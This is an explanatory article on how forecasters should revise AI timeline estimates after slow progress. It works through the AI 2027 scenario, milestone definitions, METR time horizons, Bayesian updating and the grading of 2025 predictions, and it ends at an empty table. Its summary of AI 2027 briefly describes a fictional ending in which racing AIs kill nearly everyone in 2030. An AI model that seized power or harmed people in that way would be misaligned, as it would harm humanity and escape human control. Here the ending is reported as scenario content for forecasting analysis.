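# How far a slow stretch of progress should move an AI timeline forecast

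## Timeline forecasts, scenarios and the measures used to check them

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a defined milestone, such as taking over all of a company's programming or matching human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Estimates from surveys of academics, prediction platforms and individual researchers differ widely. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Prediction markets gave even odds of AGI by 2030, and the most bullish AI companies were naming 2027 and 2028.

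During 2025 and 2026, forecasters moved some of the best-known dates later by a year or more and then earlier again. Readers had to work out whether the change was in the world, in the measurements, or only in the forecaster's model of how AI progress works. This is hardest when progress looks slow by one measure and normal by another.

### Mode and median

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one date, and usually leaves some for "never". Here is an invented example.

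| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 | 6% | 59% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% (4% a year) | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | – |

The most likely single year, the mode, is 2027, although this forecaster sees an 84% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The median is later than the mode because the milestone can arrive only a little earlier than expected but could arrive decades later, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines slowly. Either measure can also change without the other. If the forecaster moves seven percentage points of probability from 2028–2030 to the years after 2035,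 the median moves to 2031 and the mode stays at 2027.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Much of the argument about revisions concerns *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, released in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, one imagined course of events with dates and numbers. Manuel reposted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. The AI agents of mid-2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. By early 2026 OpenBrain's own AI lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and by the end of that year the job market for junior programmers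 is in turmoil. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March, an AI that can take over every intellectual part of AI research in August, and in December a superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits into two endings during 2027. In the one its writers thought more likely, the race continues and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with a fair amount of luck, its AIs turn out to be on humanity's side.

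In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions. They were less confident about the details. As he remembered it, the particular goals that the story gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the whole story likely. If each month carries a 3% chance of something extraordinary, a story built that way contains nothing extraordinary, but the chance of five such uneventful years is only about 16%.

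The forecasts in AI 2027 also become less certain further into the future. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, it treats progress up to about five times slower or faster than depicted as plausible. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because, it says, that is the last period in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

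Kokotajlo and Lifland record in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that when *AI 2027* was published, their medians, the years by which they gave AGI even odds, were 2028 and 2031 respectively. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. The story stayed in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year and, Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about an 80% chance that events run slower.

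A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title very odd because the forecasters' own medians were later. If those medians were right, 2027 would pass without the predicted events, discrediting the warning just before people needed it. The reply was that each forecaster's modal year was roughly 2027. That is a reasonable defence of the story but a weaker one of the title, since readers can't tell whether a year on a cover is a mode or a median. Kokotajlo did not always draw the distinction himself. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted him predicting agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Some newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median as if they were the same kind of number.

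### The milestones

A date means little without the milestone it belongs to. The AI Futures Project now tracks several, and expects them in a definite order.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone, Automated Coder (AC), as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. The second, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Getting from AC to SAR mainly requires better research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and of learning from the results. The third, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work, including work unrelated to AI research. This is what Kokotajlo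 and Lifland mean by AGI. Superintelligence comes after TED-AI. The order is based on the idea that automated coding speeds up experiments, which helps the company build AIs with better taste, and that once AIs do all the research, they can improve their successors at everything else.

The 2025 scenario used an older first milestone, the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined it as the point when the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. AC is a lower bar, so the same view of AI progress gives it an earlier date. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. His median for AGI was a year later.

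### The indicators

Nobody can observe directly how far off these milestones are. Forecasters therefore watch indicators, quantities that they can measure now.

Forecasters most often measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of mostly coding tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen reliability. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

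To get from a horizon to the date of a milestone, a forecaster must also estimate what horizon would suffice for it, and these estimates differ widely. For the superhuman coder, Lifland estimated a horizon of ten years and Jurkovic a month and a half. Part of the difficulty is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. The scenario treated a horizon of a little over a year on an extended version of METR's tasks as equivalent to perhaps four months on real ones.

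Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no effect, and an uplift of 2 means they finish in half the time. The speed-up of AI research as a whole is usually much smaller, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve only 15% faster. In the scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times human speed, speeds up algorithmic progress no more than fourfold.

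The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A benchmark is a fixed test, so it stops distinguishing the leading models once they get nearly everything right. A combined index can still track their progress by including newer, harder tests. ECI points have no everyday meaning, so forecasters mostly look at how many points the best score gains each year. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

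Revenue is another indicator. The AI Futures Project calculated in December 2025 that the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would at that rate reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this only a little weight, because revenue trends change all the time and it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI.

### Slower than a scenario, a trend or an expectation

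Progress in 2025 can look slow, normal or fast even on a single indicator. In the scenario, the time horizon starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in four months. Each later doubling is 15% easier, which this report takes to mean 15% shorter than the one before. A superhuman coder needs a horizon of roughly one working year, about 2,000 hours, which is twelve doublings away. Starting in April 2025, those doublings take 23 months and end in March 2027, the date in the story. METR's figures at the time gave an average doubling time of seven months for 2019–2025 and about four months from 2024 onward. If either pace continues without speeding up, the horizon reaches the same threshold years later.

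| Growth of the time horizon from April 2025 | Horizon at the end of 2025 | Date of a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every seven months | 1.2 hours | April 2032 |
| Doubles every four months | 2.4 hours | April 2029 |
| Doubles in four months, then ever faster (the scenario) | 2.9 hours | March 2027 |

A model with a horizon of two hours at the end of 2025 would have been well ahead of the long-run trend, slightly behind the recent one and clearly behind the scenario. The real figures were similarly ambiguous. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, gave METR's latest 50% horizon as 14 hours, and Lifland thought it had probably been two hours a year earlier. Those numbers, quoted from memory, imply a doubling about every 4.3 months. That is much faster than the average since 2019, about level with the pace since 2024, and slower than the scenario, in which a doubling takes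 only two and a half months by the end of the first year. Even a good first year could prove little, because in the table only half an hour of horizon at the end of 2025 separates a path that leads to 2027 from one that leads to 2029. Other indicators may also show a different pace, and coding uplift in particular can lag while the horizon grows on schedule.

A comparison with the scenario is usually summarized as a pace multiplier, which is the observed speed of progress divided by the speed predicted in the scenario. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at about 0.7 to 0.9. A comparison with a past trend shows whether progress has changed speed, and the result depends on the year in which the trend begins. Neither result is by itself a reason to revise a forecast, because the forecaster may have already expected it. Whether to revise depends on how progress compares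 with what the forecaster expected.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both expected the world to lag behind their story, in which AI overtakes the top human experts about 2.6 years after publication. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is 3.2 years after publication, which corresponds to a pace multiplier of about 0.8. Lifland's median of 2031 corresponds to about 0.4. This arithmetic is crude because it assumes a constant pace, and a forecaster might expect progress to keep up at first and stall later. Still, a multiplier of 0.8 in the first year should not have surprised Kokotajlo, and by this estimate it was faster than Lifland's median implied.

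In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, at around 2030. The first remark compares actual progress with the scenario. His own forecast had also moved later, but it started at 2028, not 2027.

A surprising indicator does not always call for a new date either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared benchmark results with forecasters' predictions for the year. The predictions were too high overall, but the author did not think that forecasters as a whole should update much as a result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. However, someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect rapid gains on them and still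 hold a long timeline. The author saw this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. A forecaster who distrusts benchmarks that much could get every 2025 score wrong and still have little reason to move the date.

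## How far a slow year should move a forecast

How far a disappointing year should move a forecast date depends on how closely the forecaster thinks the indicator tracks the milestone. The forecaster can express that judgement in numbers using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The forecaster starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date, and then estimates how likely the year's results would have been if each date were correct. Multiplying the two numbers for each date, then rescaling the products to add up to 100%, gives the revised forecast.

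### The link between indicator and milestone

Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone will arrive in exactly 3, 6 or 12 years. Over the next year, benchmark scores rise slowly. The forecaster thinks a year this slow had a 20% chance of happening if the milestone was 3 years away, and a much higher chance if it was 6 or 12 years away.

| Milestone arrives in | Prior | Chance of a slow year | Prior × chance | Revised forecast |
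|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 6 years | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 12 years | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 41% |

The three-year possibility loses more than half its probability, and the probability-weighted average of the three dates rises from 6.9 to 8.0 years. The median stays at six years, where the cumulative probability still passes 50%, so a reader who saw only the median would not know that the forecast had changed.

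Only the ratios between the chances of a slow year matter, so chances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 would have given the same result. A slow year was three times as likely under the 12-year date as under the three-year date, so the odds between those two dates go from even to three to one in favor of the 12-year date. One can also work backwards from a published revision, such as Ryan Greenblatt's after the release of GPT-5, to the strength of evidence it implies.

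A forecaster who starts with the same prior but distrusts benchmarks would consider a slow year almost as likely under one date as under another, say 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. After the same slow year, their revised forecast is about 26%, 43% and 32%, and the average date moves by three months instead of fourteen.

The two forecasters agree about what happened and agreed beforehand about when the milestone would come. They disagree about how closely the indicator tracks the milestone, and measuring the year more precisely would not settle that. The chances in the third column are also the weakest part of the calculation. Forecasters have to guess them because there is no record of past AGI arrivals to show how often a slow year came three years before AGI.

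Indicators often disagree, so the forecaster has to weigh them together. Suppose that while the benchmarks were slow, a second indicator stayed on track, and that the forecaster had given this a 60% chance if the milestone was three years away, 50% if six and 40% if twelve. Including it changes the probabilities of three, six and twelve years from 14%, 45% and 41% to about 17%, 48% and 35%. This reverses only part of the shift caused by the slow benchmarks, because the forecaster thought the second indicator was less informative than the benchmarks. Someone who thought it was more informative would end up with a shorter timeline than before the year began.

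A forecaster should multiply in each additional indicator only if it carries separate information. If two benchmarks each had the chances in the table and both came in slow, treating them as independent would cut the probability of the three-year scenario to 5%. But a single delayed model could hold back both scores, in which case the second adds almost no evidence.

### Time passing without arrival

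The calendar moves a forecast too, even if nobody measures anything. How far it moves the median depends on the shape of the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a constant 10% chance of arriving in any year, provided that it has not arrived already. The median is then about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without arrival, the chances for the years ahead are the same as before, so the median is still 6.6 years away and the median date has slipped by a full year. A forecaster with this view is right to keep putting the milestone about seven years off, even though technology forecasts that do this are a familiar joke. The view is odd for AI, because it implies that a year of research brings the milestone no closer.

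If a forecast spreads the arrival date uniformly over ten years, each year starts with a 10% chance and the median is five years away. After one year without arrival, nine equally likely years remain, and the median is 4.5 years away. That is 5.5 years from the start, half a year later than the original median.

Both results follow from one rule. If the forecaster had put probability *p* on the year that has just passed, the new median is the date at which the old cumulative probability reaches 50% plus half of *p*. The slip is therefore roughly

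slip in years ≈ (*p* ÷ 2) ÷ (probability per year around the median).

In the invented forecast in the table of yearly chances above, the milestone has a 6% chance of arriving in 2026 and an 8% chance of arriving in 2030, the year of the median. If 2026 passes without the milestone, the median moves from August 2030 to the end of that year, four and a half months later. A forecaster who had given the milestone only a 1% chance of arriving in the past year, and a 10% chance in each year around the median, should move the median by less than three weeks. If that forecaster's median moves by a whole year, other evidence or a change in the model must account for nearly all of the move.

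The probability of arrival by a fixed date falls at the same time. In the invented forecast, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 22% at the start of 2026 and 17% once 2026 has passed without arrival, even if every indicator has moved as the forecaster expected.

### How much of an observed pace to believe

The obvious way to use a pace multiplier is to divide the remaining time by it. If a milestone is another 20 months away in the scenario and actual progress has been 0.65 times as fast, reaching it takes 20 ÷ 0.65, or about 31 months.

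That calculation assumes the measured pace is exact and will continue. A forecaster who doubts either should settle somewhere between the measured pace and the pace expected beforehand. Because pace is a ratio, it is natural to average the two on a logarithmic scale, where half speed and double speed are equally far from normal. With equal weight on an expected pace of 1.0 and the measured pace of 0.65, the estimate is the square root of 1.0 × 0.65, or about 0.81. At that pace, the path takes 25 months.

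If the measurement error and the forecaster's uncertainty about the true pace are both roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, with standard deviations *e* and *s* respectively, the measurement should get a weight of *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²). Equal weights are right only when *s* and *e* are equal.

| Measurement error, compared with prior uncertainty | Weight on the measurement | Estimated pace | Length of the 20-month path |
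|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.2 | 0.92 | 22 months |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.81 | 25 months |
| Half as large | 0.8 | 0.71 | 28 months |
| None | 1.0 | 0.65 | 31 months |

A heavy discount makes sense when the measurement covers a short period with few important model releases, or when it depends on someone's judgement about how to combine revenue, benchmark scores and descriptions of AI agents into one number. It also makes sense when the cause of the slowdown looks temporary. If the world spends 12 months at a pace of 0.65, it covers 7.8 months of the scenario and falls 4.2 months behind. If the pace then returns to normal, the milestone comes 4.2 months late. If the slow pace continues over the remaining 20 months of the scenario, the total delay grows to 15 months. A discount can reduce the delay forecast for those remaining months, but not the 4.2 months already lost.

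Forecasters have less reason to discount the measurement when it covers several years, when indicators with different weaknesses agree, or when the slowdown has a lasting cause, such as a shortage of chips or money. They should also anchor on the pace they expected, not the scenario's 1.0. Someone who expected 0.8 from the start, and so already thought the path would take 25 months, would average 0.8 and 0.65 to get 0.72 and about 28 months. That is eight months longer than in the scenario, but only three months longer than this person originally expected.

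There is some experimental evidence that people discount weak evidence too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combined a controlled experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and found that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. One year's pace, estimated by judgement from a mixed set of indicators, is probably a weak signal about a milestone years away. The same finding is also a reason not to discount all evidence, since a forecaster who does so will miss the strong signals.

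A first estimate of the pace can also change. The AI Futures Project first put the pace at about 65%, and its later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90%. At the later figures, the 20-month path takes 22 to 29 months, a range that includes the discounted estimate of 25 months but not the face-value estimate of 31. One example can't show that half was the right weight, and part of the change may be due to progress speeding up rather than a mistake in the first estimate.

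### Readiness to move the other way

A forecaster who lengthens a timeline after a slow year must be prepared to shorten it after a fast one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the underlying rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The probability that someone gives a hypothesis today must equal the average of the probabilities that they might give it after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For a hypothesis H and evidence E that may or may not appear,

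P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

In the example with three dates, the products in the table add up to 0.44, so the forecaster gave a slow year a probability of 44% and a year that was not slow 56%. The chance of a slow year was 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 under the three dates, so the chance of a year that was not slow was 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Seeing such a year would have raised the probability of the three-year date from 30% to 43%. Weighting the 14% that follows a slow year by 0.44 and the 43% by 0.56 gives the original 30%.

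A forecaster who counts slow benchmark progress as proof that AGI is far off, but dismisses fast progress as hype, is making a mistake. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a loose guide has to think so in fast years as well as slow ones. Yudkowsky illustrated a more extreme version of this mistake with the priest Friedrich Spee, who in 1631 described witch trials in which both fear and calm counted as proof of a prisoner's guilt.

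The rule allows the two moves to differ in size and likelihood. In the invented forecast, there is a 94% chance that 2026 passes without the milestone, which would lower the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from 22% to 17%. There is a 6% chance that the milestone arrives in 2026, which would raise the probability to 100%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is still 22%. A forecaster can therefore expect to lower this number in most years without being biased, as long as the rare upward move would be large enough to offset the likely drop.

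Yudkowsky stated the rule for a "fixed proposition", such as "The milestone arrives by the end of 2030", whose meaning does not change as time passes. The rule does not apply to successive yearly forecasts of "The milestone arrives within five years", because the deadline moves each year. It also does not apply to a median, which is a date rather than a probability.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the milestone is 3 years away and a 40% chance that it is 12 years away. The coming year is equally likely to be slow or fast. A slow year would lower the probability of the 3-year timeline to 40% and a fast one would raise it to 80%, which average to the original 60%, as they should. The median starts at 3 years, and would jump to 12 after a slow year but stay at 3 after a fast one. The forecaster can therefore reason correctly and still know in advance that the median, if it moves,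 will move later.

If the yearly chance of arrival stays at 10%, a forecaster can be 90% sure that the median date will be a year later in twelve months' time. The 10% chance of arrival within the year does not fully offset this delay. Today's median is 6.6 years away, while the average of the possible medians a year from now, also counted from today, is 6.9 years. The mean date does not shift on average. It is now about nine and a half years away. In a year it will be ten and a half years from today with 90% probability, or about half a year from today with 10% probability, which averages nine and a half. But forecasters rarely publish means, because a forecast that leaves some probability for "never" has no finite mean date.

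Several revisions in a row that move a forecaster's median later are poor evidence of bias. To check the forecaster for consistency, readers need each forecast to give the probability of the same milestone by the same calendar date.

### Tests of over- and under-reaction

Even with those probabilities, a forecaster has to decide how much movement is too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test that does not require knowing what the evidence was. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are probably reacting to noise.

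In their example, a person waits to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The starting probability is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin shows heads and the second tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, and the movement is 5/16. If the first shows tails, the probability drops straight to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. The average movement over all four possible results is 3/16.

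The identity permits more movement than many people would expect. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a probability that starts at 50% and moves in steps of one percentage point until it reaches 0% or 100%, which takes about 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence came in evenly over ten years, the forecast would move four or five times a week. Kwa expects fewer moves in practice, because a few large events carry much of the evidence. In Augenblick and Rabin's terms, each step has a squared size of 0.0001, so 2,500 of them add up to 0.25, the uncertainty at the start. Steps of ten points would take 25 on average, so a forecaster who revises the chance of AGI by 2030 by ten points twice a year is not obviously overreacting.

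Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who gave about 593,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 points for a belief near 50%. The tendency also persisted within individuals. Among those who gave an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. A betting market on sports events had only about 5% too much movement.

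Excess movement has more than one possible cause. A person may overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew, and the 20% figure alone does not separate the two. For the revisions of a single AI forecaster, the test has larger limits:

- One history can show too much movement only in extreme cases. For a probability that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin believe from numerical work that the 95% cutoff is about 1.31. A 20-point swing contributes 0.04, so a forecaster could make about 30 such swings before crossing it.
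- One history can't show too little movement. A Bayesian who is waiting for a disaster that never comes will drift smoothly towards certainty in tiny steps, and a stubborn forecaster can look the same.
- Expected values allow no test unless the forecaster also states their uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be the likely result of rational updating in some situation. A mean arrival date given without a spread falls under that result, and a median is freer still because it need not balance at all.

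The test detects overreaction more often when it has more histories, but it needs many. In their simulations of people who moderately overreacted to each signal, it detected the overreaction in 10% of trials with ten complete histories and in 62% with a hundred. An AI timeline provides only one history, which is still incomplete.

Another approach is to look for patterns between successive revisions. If a forecaster's probability for a fixed event tends to fall after it has just fallen, the earlier revisions were probably too small. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this kind of check in 1987. Augenblick and Rabin found such tests weaker than their own at detecting the biases they studied. With a hundred histories, the best of these tests caught the same overreaction in 14% of trials. They note that such tests may do better when people overreact and then correct themselves in the next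 period. Two or three published revisions are too few for any of these methods.

None of this shows whether small or large revisions are more accurate. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied that question in *Small steps to accuracy*, using data on 515 forecasters and 481 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. To avoid circularity, they measured each person's habits on half the questions and accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Always answering 50% scores 0.5.

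Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43. But the small revisions were mostly a sign of a good first forecast, which needed little correction. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank every revision by 30% and recalculated everyone's final forecasts, the scores got worse by up to 4%. Enlarging the revisions by 20–30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. A forecaster who shrinks every revision to imitate the best performers would therefore lose accuracy.

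The recalculation suggests slight underreaction, but the same group moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. Both can be true because people can revise their forecasts back and forth too much and still stop short of the right answer. Both studies drew on the same tournament, so they are not independent evidence about human forecasters in general.

The tournament also differed from AI timeline forecasting. Half of its questions closed within 81 days, and participants could see their scores and ranks throughout the season. Most of the evidence arrived in subtle pieces, such as shifts in public mood or new economic figures. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not hold where single events are highly informative, as when a clinical trial publishes its data in a few steps. A major model release may be more like the trial, so the tournament results don't show that it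 is a mistake to move an AGI date by two years all at once after such a release.

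## Grading 2025 against the AI 2027 scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compares their scenario with events up to the end of 2025. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI agents and AI companies held up. The paper estimates that AI progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, based on the growth of the scenario's predicted quantities taken together.

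Lifland and Kokotajlo's method has four steps. The forecaster writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates their speed relative to the trajectory and adjusts the timing of the rest of the forecast to match. The third step matters because the speed estimate is of little use if events are following a different trajectory. Someone who expects AI to transform programming and then stall could accept every grade for 2025 and still reject the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo drew from those grades.

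### The pace of one prediction

A reader can work out a rough multiplier for a single prediction from dates. Take the level that the real world has reached, find when the scenario reached it, and compare the two waits, both counted from publication in April 2025:

pace = time the scenario took to reach the level ÷ time the world took to reach it

Valuation is the easiest prediction to grade. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure was roughly 0.4 times as fast as predicted. Lifland later gave the project's own figure as 44%.

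AI 2027 gives only a starting score and a target for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, so the grader must assume a path between them. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score Lifland and Kokotajlo counted was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 0.19 times the predicted pace if the path is a straight line.

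| Measure | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.19 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | About 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | One set of METR measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
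| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on pace | – |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rises from its level in early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario began | 0.17 |

The SWE-bench figure is the straight-line calculation above. The revenue figure follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%.

The SWE-bench grade depends heavily on when it is measured. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, which is 9 of the 13 points. The pace at year's end was about 0.2 if "mid-2025" means the end of June, and about 0.4 if it means the end of August. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 had predicted 88% for the end of the year, which Epoch AI judged fairly close. Missing by seven points is a small error in the score but a large one in the pace, because the expected gain was itself small. A reader noted under the AI Futures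 Project's grading that OpenAI no longer considers SWE-bench a good measure of the best coding models, because some of its test cases are flawed and models had seen solutions in training. Flawed test cases can lower scores and leaked solutions can raise them, so it is hard to tell whether the grade is too high or too low.

The scenario predicted revenue better than the survey's respondents, who underestimated the AGI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Its grade for valuation was poor, but a few months later Lifland thought that valuations were about back on the scenario's trend, which reaches $1 trillion in April 2026. A private company's official valuation changes mostly when it raises money or its shareholders sell, so a grade taken between two such deals can soon be out of date.

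Computing power grew about as predicted, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. The scenario includes a model trained with 10^27 operations, 50 times its figure for GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They called their uncertainty extremely wide because companies now disclose so little about training.

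### Two curves for the time horizon

The 80% time horizon got two grades from the same measurements because the first curve used for comparison was drawn wrongly. Lifland and Kokotajlo had published that curve in April 2025 to show how the horizon would grow at the scenario's speed. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace the curve predicted. The corrected curve is a central trajectory from the same 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It climbs more slowly through 2025, and the horizon grew at 1.04 times its pace. Nine months of real progress therefore equal about six months on the original curve and about nine and a half on the corrected one.

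The 1.04 grade is the right one for judging how well the 2025 model predicted horizons, because a mistake in a graph is no evidence against the model behind it. The 0.66 grade is better for judging the published prediction, since readers saw that curve. The AI Futures Project has since built a new model, and Lifland and Kokotajlo say that predictions made with it in April 2025 would have received a grade between 0.66 and 1.04.

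The choice of curve will matter more for 2026. The old model's central trajectory has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks by the end of 2026. A trajectory that the project built by hand in the new model to match the scenario's speed has it reaching about a working year, which is about 17 times as long, or four doublings. A three-week horizon in December 2026 would therefore be on schedule by the first curve but far behind by the second.

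### A lower starting point

The worst grade, 17%, was for the speed-up of AI software research as a whole, which includes the programmers' speed-up. Nobody can observe the overall speed-up directly, so Lifland and Kokotajlo had to estimate it both times. By early 2026 they thought their original estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario.

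Invented numbers show what this does to the grade.

| AI makes research faster by | April 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In the scenario | 20% | 40% |
| In reality, by a later estimate | 11% | 22% |

Both rows double in nine months, so AI's contribution is growing exactly as fast as predicted. But the scenario reached 22% about five weeks after publication, while the world took nine months, so the formula above gives a pace of only 0.14. Kokotajlo has described the real case similarly, saying that the line has about the slope he expected but is lower throughout. In a comment under the grading, an AI Futures Project author said that this method "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly.

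A critic can answer that this measure matters more than the others because the scenario reaches superintelligence in 2027 by having AI speed up its own development. On that view, a low grade here should worry a believer in short timelines more than good revenue should reassure them. In the example, the world is nearly eight months behind the scenario, and its research is running about 13% slower. If both lines keep doubling every nine months, the world stays eight months behind, and the scenario's 21 months before full coding automation become 29. Treating 0.14 as a speed and projecting it forward would wrongly stretch those 21 months to almost 13 years. In their later regrading, the authors acknowledged that a revised starting level makes the "pace" framing less natural.

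### Averaging the grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 predictions. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave an overall pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the choice of means and medians. Without grouping by category, the mean of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. Those seven have 47% of the weight in a direct average, but would have 20% as one of five equal categories. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and it can track capabilities directly. That is a good reason not to let computing power dominate, since a company can buy chips on schedule and still get disappointing models. But averaging by category can give an educated guess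 about the research speed-up as much weight as all seven predictions about computing power.

Averaging paces gives a different forecast date from averaging arrival times. At a pace of 1.04, the 21 months to full coding automation take 20 months, and at 0.17 they take 124. The average of those two times is 72 months, but the average of the two paces, about 0.6, gives 35 months. The project averaged paces, which keeps one very slow measure from delaying the forecast date by years. That was probably the better choice here, given what the 17% measures.

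### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between December 2027 and June 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the range as late 2027 to mid-2029. Repeating the calculation with the other averages shows how much the dates depend on the choice of method.

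| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
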